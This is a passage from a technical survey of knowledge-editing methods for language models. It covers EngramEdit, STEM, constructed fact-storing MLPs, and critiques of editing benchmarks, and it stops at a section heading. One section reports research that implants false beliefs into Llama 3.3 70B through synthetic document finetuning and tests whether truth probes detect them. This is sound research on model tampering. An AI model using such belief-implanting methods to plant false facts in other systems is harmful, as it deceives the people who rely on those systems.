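On ZsRE, EngramEdit scored 97.3% for edit success and 93.7% for paraphrase success, compared with 85.1% and 78.7% for MoEEdit. Locality is harder to judge on ZsRE because the unedited model answered only 41.6% of the unrelated questions correctly. In a separate comparison, EngramEdit lost about one in eight of the answers that had been correct, which was 5.3% of all the unrelated answers, compared with 2.3% for MoEEdit. EngramEdit preserved unrelated answers better than MoEEdit on CounterFact but worse on ZsRE.

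After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general language and knowledge tasks. Its score fell most on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, perhaps because an edit can change the representation of one sentence but not the other. Each task had only 100 test questions, so small losses would be hard to detect.

The MQuAKE benchmark tests whether a model can combine edited facts. In one case, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the United Kingdom's head of state. The model then has to name the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen. The table shows the percentage of cases answered correctly, by the number of facts needed.

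| Method | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, direct answer | 7.9 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| EngramEdit, direct answer | 9.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Finetuning, step by step | 12.6 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| EngramEdit, step by step | 36.9 | 20.1 | 15.1 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the model edited with EngramEdit answered about 25% of all 3,000 cases correctly, nearly three times as many as with finetuning, the next-best method. The two methods were about equal when the model answered directly. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps helps because it puts the names of intermediate subjects into the text. Once the model has written "United Kingdom", that phrase can retrieve its edited entry. The phrase never appears in a direct answer, so the model cannot retrieve the entry.

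### Which prompts can an edit affect?

An editor using EngramEdit can search a prompt for the edited phrases. If the prompt contains none of them, the model computes its answer just as it did before the edit. With most editing methods, nobody can tell in advance which prompts an edit will disturb.

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits, then retested the model on 17,534 unrelated prompts it had handled correctly before. It got 567 wrong. In 523 of those cases (92%), the model had retrieved at least one edited entry, usually from an edit other than the one the prompt was meant to test. The remaining 44 errors may come from small rounding differences between runs.

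Edits are also easy to undo. Each fact used about five edited entries on average. When the researchers disabled the entries for a fact, the model went back to favouring the old object on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where the edits had worked. The remaining 11% is close to the share of prompts on which the model already favoured the new object before editing. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen entries reversed none of the successes.

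When facts share an entry, withdrawing one can affect the others, because disabling the entry removes its changes for all of them. But after 5,000 edits, only 285 of the 22,778 edited n-grams served more than one fact. The 433 facts that shared these n-grams accounted for 48 of the 49 failed edits.

As with SCAN, the subject's name doesn't indicate which relation the prompt is about. A question about what the Eiffel Tower is made of retrieves the same edited entries as one about its location, and later layers have to distinguish which of the two the change applies to. The term for "Eiffel Tower is a" helps somewhat, but CounterFact doesn't measure how much. Two edits to the same subject could also conflict, since their prompts may use the same entries but need different changes to them.

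Names shared by more than one thing pose a similar problem. An edit about the basketball player Michael Jordan would also apply to a professor of the same name. Engram's gate might weaken an entry that doesn't suit the context, but LongCat-Flash-Lite has no such gate. Cai and colleagues adapt their equations to gated tables but ran all their experiments on LongCat-Flash-Lite, so the method has yet to be tested on DeepSeek's models.

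### Finetuning a small part of the memory

A simpler approach is sparse finetuning, which trains only the memory entries that the model retrieves when it processes the new fact. It suits any architecture that uses a few memory entries at a time, such as one with memory layers. These layers resemble MLP layers, but they store far more keys and values and return only the values whose keys best match the current activation. Unlike an n-gram table, a memory layer could in principle retrieve the same entry for two phrasings that share no words, if the model represents them similarly.

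Cai and colleagues finetuned LongCat-Flash-Lite's n-gram entries in two ways, training either only the entries used at the subject's last token or the entries used at every token of the prompt. The table shows the results after 2,000 CounterFact edits, with and without the four generated rewordings.

| Method | Rewordings used | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
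| Finetuning, all tokens | No | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| Finetuning, all tokens | Yes | 93.8 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| Finetuning, subject only | No | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Finetuning, subject only | Yes | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| EngramEdit | No | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| EngramEdit | Yes | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Training fewer entries did much less damage. Hashing may explain some of the difference. The version that trained all tokens changed the original tables, where unrelated phrases can share a row, while the subject-only version stored its changes by exact phrase.

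Much of EngramEdit's advantage on CounterFact comes from its rewordings. Given the same rewordings, subject-only finetuning reached 90.7% paraphrase success, just over six points below EngramEdit. On ZsRE, the calculation itself mattered far more. Finetuning with the rewordings reached 67.2% edit success and 64.2% paraphrase success, both about 30 points below EngramEdit.

MoEEdit's paraphrase success on CounterFact fell from 67.1% to 59.8% with the rewordings. The rewordings did help the methods that edit an n-gram table, possibly because each new wording gives them more entries that can carry the edit.

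### STEM: one vector for each token

STEM goes further than Engram and gives every token its own vector inside an MLP layer. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, start from the type of MLP layer common in current models, which has three matrices:

output = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here x is the layer's input, σ is a simple non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. STEM replaces Ux with a vector from a table:

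output = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ u[t])

where u[t] is the vector stored for the current token t. The vector is the same wherever the token appears, but the term σ(Gx) still depends on context and determines how much of each element gets through. When Sadhukhan and colleagues put the table in place of Gx instead, a small model did worse than one without any table, probably because it lost this sensitivity to context.

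The main models use STEM in a third of the MLP layers. At the larger of the two sizes tested, the STEM model used 1.41 billion parameters per token and averaged 56.6% on eight benchmarks, while an ordinary model used 1.50 billion and averaged 55.8%. The STEM model also needed slightly less computation per token, although its tables raised the total number of parameters to 6.75 billion.

Because each vector belongs to a known token, an editor can swap vectors without changing the prompt. Sadhukhan and colleagues prompted the model for the capital of Spain. When they replaced the vectors for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in every STEM layer, the model wrote about Berlin instead of Madrid. They left "Spain" unchanged in the prompt and in the ordinary embedding at the start of the model.

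Swapping names with different numbers of tokens takes an extra step. If the new name has fewer tokens than the old one, the editor can repeat some of the new name's vectors or add padding. If it has more, the editor can keep only the most informative vectors. Averaging the new name's vectors and using the average at every position worked in both cases. With such swaps, the model answered a prompt about the United States by describing Prague, London or Sacramento, depending on whether the new vectors came from the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom or California.

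The swap replaces the subject rather than editing a fact about it. After the swap to California, the model named Sacramento as the capital and also described its river, climate and museums. Like the exchange of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the swap needs a donor, so it could not make Barcelona the capital of Spain.

In principle, an editor could search for a new vector for "Spain" that changes only the capital. Making that vector permanent would still affect every prompt that contains the token. The problem would be worse for names made of common words, since "United" appears in the names of countries, airlines and football clubs. EngramEdit's results suggest how large the effect could be. When Cai and colleagues let it edit single tokens as well as longer n-grams, locality fell from 85.2% to 74.6%, with no gain in edit or paraphrase success.

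### Building an MLP from a list of facts

The methods so far change a few entries in a trained memory. If we had a complete list of the facts an MLP layer should hold, we could instead calculate its weights from the list and replace the whole layer. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out how to do this and when a transformer can use the result.

They start from a Hebbian memory, a classic design that stores each pair of vectors by adding their product to a matrix. For facts with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the matrix is

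W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

When the input is the key for fact i, the output is

Wkᵢ = (kᵢ·kᵢ)vᵢ + Σ (kₜ·kᵢ)vₜ

where the sum on the right covers every other fact t. The first term is the signal, which contains the right value. The second is cross-talk, in which other values leak in because their keys overlap with kᵢ.

The model then chooses the object whose value vector has the largest dot product with the output. The decoding margin is the right object's dot product minus the largest dot product among the other objects. A positive margin means the memory gives the right answer when it receives the exact key.

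As an example with invented numbers, suppose the memory places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the Louvre in Paris. The tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. The value for Rome is (1, 0) and the value for Paris is (0, 1). When the input is the tower's key, the output is

1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.6)

Rome scores 1 and Paris scores 0.6, which leaves a margin of 0.4.

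In a transformer, however, attention rarely delivers the exact key, because it mixes in information from other tokens. If the input is (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), its overlap with the tower's key is still 1, but its overlap with the Louvre's key rises to 1.08. Paris now scores highest, even though the memory stores the right answer for the exact key.

Garcia and colleagues confirmed this with a synthetic task in which a prompt contains one key among meaningless tokens. They trained an attention-only transformer block, froze it, and inserted MLPs of different widths to hold the facts. Each MLP stored all the facts as soon as its smallest margin was positive, but the whole block did not answer reliably until the margin was well above zero.

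To increase the margin, their MLP replaces the dot product of two keys with an approximation of its square. This reduces an overlap of 0.6 to 0.36 while leaving an exact match at 1. The layer has the form

MLP(x) = D(Ax ⊙ Gx)

with random numbers in A and G. Only D depends on the facts, and a formula gives it directly, without any training. If the keys and values point in random directions, the smallest margin is at least

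1 − c√(F log F / md)

where F is the number of facts, m is the number of hidden neurons, d is the number of dimensions of each key and value, and c is a constant. To keep the margin steady, the number of parameters therefore has to grow slightly faster than the number of facts. Garcia and colleagues prove that this growth rate is the best possible. They also give a version of the bound for keys and values that cluster together, as they do in real language models. Clustering increases cross-talk, so the same number of facts needs a larger MLP.

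This construction lets an editor swap in an MLP that holds revised facts and leave the attention layers unchanged. When Garcia and colleagues edited 10% of a set of facts this way, the transformer gave nearly all the new answers and kept nearly all the answers that should not have changed. On a score that combines both results, the worst of the existing methods got about 30%.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), describes a swap of this kind in more detail, using transformers with only one layer. With 10% of the facts edited, its method achieved twice the editing score of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The swap raised the model's loss on tokens unrelated to the facts by about 3%.

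Both papers present the swap as a proof of concept, and applying it to a large language model would be much harder. In these experiments, the researchers knew every fact the MLP had to hold. Nobody knows every fact held in a layer of a model trained on ordinary text, and any fact they missed would be lost in the swap. An ordinary MLP layer also does work other than recalling facts. Since Hochman and colleagues found that most facts depend on several layers, replacing one layer might not be enough. The method would be more practical for a model designed to keep its facts in one replaceable layer.

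## Does the model use an inserted fact as it uses a learned one?

A model that learned from ordinary text that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can name the river beside the tower, plan a day of sightseeing around it, and correct someone who says the tower is in Rome. Most tests of editing check only whether the model gives the new object, usually in response to a prompt close to the one used for the edit. A model could pass them by linking one phrasing to one answer. When researchers have tested edited facts more broadly, most editing methods have done much worse.

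### How the usual tests help the model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual way of scoring edits with the way researchers score ordinary question answering. They found that the usual tests make the task easier in four ways:

- The prompt is the bare question used for the edit, with no instructions around it.
- While the model produces its answer, the testing software feeds it the correct tokens, whatever it predicted. Researchers call this teacher forcing.
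- The software cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer.
- The score is the share of tokens that match, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

One test question is whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose each name is one token and the model first predicts "Juan". Teacher forcing replaces "Juan" with "Horacio" before the next prediction. If the model then predicts "Coppola", it scores 50% because it got one of the two tokens right. Without teacher forcing, it would have continued from "Juan" and might have named someone else.

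In the realistic version of the test, the model receives instructions before the question and generates each token from its own earlier output until it stops. Another language model then judges the whole answer. Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and scored each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing. With single edits to Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged 38.5% in this test, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

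They then changed the conditions one at a time, using Llama 3 8B and testing it on 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. Scores are percentages, and ROME here refers to a corrected version of the original method.

| Test conditions | Finetuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
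| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model runs until it stops by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues say that GRACE and WISE fell furthest mainly because the edited models added false statements after the right answer. That explanation fits WISE, whose largest drop came when the model could keep generating after the answer. But GRACE's score was already near zero by that point, probably because the instructions moved the prompt's activation outside the radius of the stored entry, so the model never used GRACE's table of edits.

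Some answers lost points for reasons that had little to do with the inserted fact. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, but a reader could still use the answer. Other answers contradicted themselves. A model edited to answer "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day went on to say that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

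After 1,000 successive edits, the average realistic score fell to about 10%. Finetuning kept 41% on average across three models, far more than any other method.

### Which tests did the feature and lookup editors use?

Yang and colleagues tested only two of the methods that store edits in added memory, GRACE and WISE. They cite the WISE paper as an example of the usual scoring. The REMEDI and EngramEdit papers used CounterFact's lenient scoring, which doesn't require the model to write an answer, while the SCAN paper used the stricter top-answer rule.

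The remaining tests can be compared by their results for GRACE. In the papers on WISE, MEMOIR, MicroEdit and SCAN, GRACE scored between 90% and 100% for edit success on ZsRE or CounterFact. Under the realistic conditions, it never scored above 3.6% on either dataset. All four papers must therefore have used easier conditions, and their own methods would probably score lower on a realistic test too.

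How many edits these methods would lose when instructions are added to the prompt depends partly on the gate that decides when an edit applies. EngramEdit looks up the few tokens that end at the subject's name, so instructions earlier in the prompt can't stop it from retrieving an edit. SCAN compares features at the subject's last token, and instructions could change those features somewhat. MicroEdit's gate depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the prompt, and added instructions would contain tokens that the SAE wasn't trained to reconstruct during the edit.

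### Testing the consequences of an edit

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, other facts have to change too, such as the country the tower is in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. After an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the benchmark tests the model with six kinds of question.

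| What it tests | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| A fact about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Indirect reference to the subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
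| Other objects of the same relation | Who is Prince's other sibling? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on recent changes to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false edits about popular ones. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions. The model writes up to 20 tokens, and its answer counts as correct if they include the right object. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions the model could answer before the edit.

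Even so, the weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. Scores were at least 86.8% in every setting when the subject was given another name, but they were much lower for logical consequences. ROME averaged 26.5% on logical consequences in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-J, it scored 53.8% on them for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, probably because the model knows many more related facts about popular subjects that would have to change.

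Cohen and colleagues also tested unedited models by stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and by 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. So the models could often work out the consequences of a new fact when the prompt stated it. Much of the failure must come from how the edit inserts the fact, rather than from a general inability to reason with it.

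Comparisons between methods on this benchmark need care because each method is scored on a different set of successful edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) started with 100 edits, but its scores covered from 18 to 99 of them, depending on the condition.

### One edit, two steps

Suppose an edit has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and we ask which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. To answer "the Tiber" directly, the model has to do roughly the following in a single pass:

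1. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the edit writes a vector that leads to Rome.
2. Attention carries this information to a later position in the prompt.
3. A later layer uses "Rome" to retrieve "Tiber".

An edit trained only to produce the word "Rome" ensures that the information reaches the output, but it may appear too late, or in the wrong form, for the layers that recall facts about Rome to use it. If it first appears after those layers, the model can't look up those facts in that pass. The model may also still retrieve "Seine" from the tower through a route the edit didn't change.

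*MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether a model uses an inserted fact as it uses a learned one by asking questions that require two or more facts. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), one widely used set has 1,000 cases each of two-step, three-step and four-step questions. Another has 1,868 cases based on real changes over time. Most of these cases need two steps, and each includes three wordings of its question.

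On the real changes, GPT-J recalled the edited facts almost perfectly with every method that *MQuAKE* tested except finetuning. But it answered the multi-step questions much less accurately than the unedited model answered the original questions, and its accuracy fell further as researchers made more edits at once. Having the model write out its reasoning helped a great deal, as it later did for EngramEdit.

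When a model writes out its reasoning steps, it divides the work between several forward passes. Many current models reason this way before they answer, so tests that ask for an immediate answer may understate how well an edit would work in them. But longer reasoning also gives the original fact more chances to reappear.

### When the prompt doesn't name the subject

The model may also need the edited fact in the second step of its reasoning. If we ask where the tower built for the 1889 World's Fair stands, the model first has to identify the Eiffel Tower and then recall its location. The question doesn't contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so an edit tied to those words may not take effect.

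EngramEdit is the clearest case. This question contains none of the edited phrases, so the model would give its original answer unless it wrote out the tower's name first. Other names for the same subject cause the same problem. The model would not retrieve an edit stored under "Prince" when it reached the end of "Prince Roger Nelson", so the editor would have to add entries for the full name.

ROME's weight change is always present, so in principle it could take effect whenever the model represents the Eiffel Tower. But ROME edits one layer, by default layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J. If the model doesn't represent the tower until layer 12, the edited layer has already run. Even if the model represents the tower sooner, the activation may differ from the key, which ROME computed from prompts containing the tower's name.

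*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates two-step questions that use the edited fact first from those that use it second. Its subset of MQuAKE has 240 of the first kind and 359 of the second, so questions that imply the edited fact's subject without naming it are a substantial part of the benchmark.

Studies disagree on how much worse ROME does when a question refers to the edited subject indirectly. In tests by Cao and colleagues, it did much worse on these questions than on ones that needed a fact about the new object. Cohen and colleagues found no such gap in GPT-2 XL, where ROME averaged 37.9% and 37.7% on the two kinds of question. However, they had excluded questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit, which may have left mostly cases where it easily identified the implied subject.

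### Twenty-four false facts

The most thorough comparison of inserted and learned facts is by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, and tested whether the model used each one as it would use something learned in pretraining. The facts came in four kinds:

| Kind | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
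| Technically false but plausible | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| False event before the model's training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| False event after the training data ends | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of inserting it:

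- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- AlphaEdit: they broke the description into single claims and turned each into an edit, such as changing the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F.
- Synthetic document finetuning: a language model wrote 40,000 documents set in the false world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then finetuned the model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

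The documents average about 500 tokens, so each fact took about 20 million tokens of synthetic text. Generating them cost around $80 per fact.

### Does the fact affect other tasks?

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks where the fact mattered but the prompt didn't state it. For the cake temperature, they asked for software for a smart oven, for safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens would wear out sooner, so the false temperature should affect the budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

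With prompting and document finetuning, the model used the inserted facts in these tasks, though less well when the facts contradicted basic knowledge. AlphaEdit did poorly, often inserting one claim or consequence without making the model's other answers consistent with it.

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage here because it is designed for short facts with a clear subject and object. A claim about a vote's "surprisingly narrow" margin has neither. Short edits lost the context that connected the claims, while longer ones mixed that context into the key. Giving AlphaEdit more wordings of each claim didn't consistently help. The results are good evidence that separate edits don't combine into a coherent story, but they provide less evidence about how well AlphaEdit would handle a single change, such as a new capital city.

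With the total held at 40,000 documents, training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well on direct questions as training on many kinds of document, but much less well on the indirect tasks. Two models can therefore give the same answers to direct questions even though only one uses the fact elsewhere.

### Does the fact survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues then tried to recover the original fact. They told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the false fact, and had a second language model argue against the false fact over four turns.

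Facts inserted by prompting or AlphaEdit often failed these tests. Those inserted by document finetuning mostly passed, except for some that contradict basic knowledge. One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved a constitutional amendment on abortion in 2022. When asked what was wrong with its earlier answer, the prompted model replied that voters had rejected the amendment, with 59% against, while the finetuned model repeated that it had passed.

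The finetuned models weren't always consistent. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues varied the length of reasoning up to 1,200 tokens for six of the facts in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering. The model switched between the true and false versions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This could mean that the facts were well established, but the researchers point out that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned.

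The more probable the false answer was under the unedited model, the better the insertion worked, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. Facts about events after the training data ends are therefore an easy test. Slocum and colleagues based these facts on surprising real events, and the unedited model often already gave the false version a higher probability.

Finetuning still inserted the more plausible facts when each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and untrue. It failed to insert a fact when the training examples were conversations in which the model had instructions to pretend that the fact was true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model then learned to play a role and kept its ordinary answers separate from that role.

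### Does it look like a true fact inside the model?

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 statements unrelated to the inserted facts and applied it to the edited models. When a false fact had been inserted by prompting or document finetuning, the probe usually classified it as true and the original fact as false, except for facts that contradict basic knowledge.

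Prompting passed this test even though the model often abandoned prompted facts when challenged, so passing this kind of probe doesn't show that a fact will last. For a harder test, the researchers used document finetuning to insert 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a probe specifically to separate true statements from false ones, including the inserted ones. Each time, they tested the probe on a topic left out of its training.

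This probe detected most of the inserted falsehoods, but it missed all five about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. Those eight were indistinguishable from true facts, at least with a linear classifier.

A probe can also detect things other than falsehood. Slocum and colleagues used an SAE to examine what the probe relied on, and found features for false statements, for hypothetical scenarios, and for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may partly have detected the documents' style.

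Slocum and colleagues did not test SAE, transcoder or lookup editors, but part of the result is predictable for editors with a gate. A GRACE entry for the standard cake temperature would almost certainly not match a question about a bakery's maintenance budget, so the model would still base its estimate on 350°F. Such an editor can only affect indirect questions that trigger its gate, however good the stored vector is.

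### The original fact is still there

Tests of behaviour don't explain why an edit fails to carry over. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the weights that ROME and MEMIT change, asking whether different edits depend on the same positions in the edited matrix.

To find out, they trained a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the matrix, and multiplied the two element by element:

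masked weights = (W + ΔW) ⊙ K

A zero in the mask removes a weight, and a one keeps it. Training rewarded masks for making the original object more probable than the new one, removing few weights, and keeping the model's output close to the unedited model's. For ROME, each mask was trained on 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, each was trained on 1,000 edits made together and tested on 1,000 different ones. The table gives the results on the unseen edits, in percent.

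| Method | Model | Weights removed | Original object more probable again | Same top answer as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

The original objects must have come from the rest of the model, because a single mask could not contain the answers to a thousand or more facts that were not in its training data. So the edits had not erased those objects. This fits the finding that models can recall most facts through more than one set of layers.

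Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each layer raised the score of the object. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer raised it about 35 times as much for ROME's new fact as for an ordinary one (4.55 against 0.13). Attention in later layers then contributed much more than usual, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. The mask removed most of the extra attention. The researchers conclude that the edit works by writing an unusually strong signal, which draws attention away from the original fact.

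Attention also carries the answer to the end of the prompt in normal recall, so its involvement alone doesn't show that an edit is shallow. However, its effect is unusually strong after an edit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new object an average probability of 87%, whereas the unedited model gave the original object only 4.5%. The difference was much smaller in Llama 3.2, where both averages were below 0.1%.

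Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as evidence that edits need the masked weights. The drop suggests that most do, but the edits that still succeeded must have worked without those weights.

### A different route to the same word

In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared edited facts with learned facts that have the same object. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to London, the comparison uses facts about London that the model already knows, such as "The River Thames flows through London". They recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt, where the model is about to output "London".

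In GPT-J edited with ROME, the activations for edited facts diverged from those for learned facts in the middle layers and stayed separate. The probability of the object rose gradually through the layers for learned facts, but for edited ones it jumped in the middle layers and soon levelled off. Jeong and colleagues describe this as a shortcut to the target word that bypasses the model's normal reasoning.

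They then tried to make the edited fact follow the usual path. At each layer ℓ from 13 to 17, they averaged the activations for up to 64 known facts about the new object to get an anchor, φℓ. While ROME searched for its target value, they added a penalty for pointing in a different direction from the anchors:

L = L(ROME) + 5 × average over ℓ of [1 − cos(hℓ, φℓ)]

Here hℓ is the activation for the edited prompt. The penalty is zero if hℓ points in the same direction as the anchor at every layer.

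The edited activations did move closer to those for learned facts, but accuracy on multi-step questions improved only slightly.

| Model | ROME | ROME with STEAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 32.4 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.8 | 45.9 |

ROME's paraphrase success was at least 97.9% in all three models, so nearly all the difficulty was in using the fact rather than recalling it. The small gains suggest that the unusual path is only part of the problem. Matching the average activation for "London" may help the model treat the new object as London, but it doesn't update the other facts that depend on where the tower is. The model must also already know at least 32 facts about the new object, so the method doesn't work for objects that are obscure or new to the model.

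### Do these findings apply to added directions and lookup tables?

Holmov and colleagues tested only weight edits, as did Jeong and colleagues. Their conclusion that the original fact remains in the model also applies to added vectors and attached tables, because those methods leave the original weights unchanged.

Whether the new fact takes a similar shortcut depends on where the edit acts. REMEDI adds its vector at the subject's last token, where ROME's weight change also takes effect, and its vectors were often very long, so they could draw too much attention in the same way. SCAN and EngramEdit also insert their changes at the subject and search for ones that make the new object probable, which likewise favors a strong signal. EngramEdit's change, however, enters through a table that the model learned to use in training.

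SAKE, by contrast, edits the output of the last layer. No attention layer follows, so extra attention can't explain its success. Its path from the edit to the new word is even shorter than ROME's. MicroEdit acts almost as late, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. To use a fact inserted this late, the model would have to write out the new answer first and then reason from that text.

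## What else changes when a fact is edited?

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome can also change answers that nobody meant to change. Different tests reveal different kinds of damage:

- Other facts about the tower may change, such as its height. RippleEdits has questions that test for this, but few papers on editing use them.
- Similar subjects, such as the Louvre, may change too. CounterFact's locality prompts test for this.
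- The model's text may become less fluent. Its perplexity on ordinary text then rises, as it did with ROME in the comparison with GRACE.
- General abilities may decline. Benchmarks unrelated to the edits can detect this if researchers repeat them as the edits accumulate.

Weight edits can cause all of these problems. A gated edit can't affect a prompt that doesn't open its gate, so it tends to fail in other ways.

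### How one edit leaks into another

Suppose the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.3. To edit the tower, we need to add a vector r to the layer's output at the tower's key, k. The simplest weight change that does this is ΔW = rkᵀ. At the Louvre's key, q, the same change adds

ΔWq = r(k·q) = 0.3r

so the Louvre gets 30% of the push towards Rome. The model may still answer "Paris", but these leaks accumulate. Suppose each later edit writes a vector as long as r in an unrelated direction, and its key also has a similarity of 0.3 to the tower's. After 11 such edits, the stray vector at the tower's key is about as long as r itself (0.3 × √11 ≈ 1). After 1,000 it is more than nine times as long.

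ROME's matrix C reduces the leak by making the edit rely less on directions in which ordinary keys vary a lot. Some leakage remains unless the keys have no overlap after this correction. In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) prove that when several edits are made together, the error at one key is at most the sum of the other edits' sizes, each multiplied by the overlap between that edit's key and the key in question. They describe the overlap as proportional to cosine similarity, though this holds exactly only if the correction treats every direction alike.

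### Gradual decline, then sudden collapse

Early papers mostly tested one edit at a time. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, using CounterFact. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but locality fell steadily and the model slowly forgot earlier edits. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly forgot almost all the earlier edits and could no longer perform ordinary language tasks, and new edits began to fail.

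A single edit triggered the breakdown. When Gupta and colleagues applied one of these "disabling edits" to an unedited model, it broke that model too. On average, disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, produced no single edit of this kind. It erased roughly a third as many facts as ROME, and GPT-J did not break down until about 1,400 edits.

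GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before MEMIT edits caused the model to collapse, so high edit success doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its other abilities.

Researchers later released R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME designed to prevent these collapses, but it did not solve the problem of accumulating edits. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, tested both versions on a long sequence of ZsRE edits. With either version, the edited model gave the new answer only 4% of the time, compared with 28% for the unedited model.

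Making the edits together helps a lot. In an early test with 10,000 ZsRE facts, Meng and colleagues found that MEMIT reached 96.7% edit success inserting them in one batch, while ROME reached 21.0% inserting them one by one. But facts change at different times, and an editor can't wait until all the changes are known.

### Making sequential edits behave like a batch

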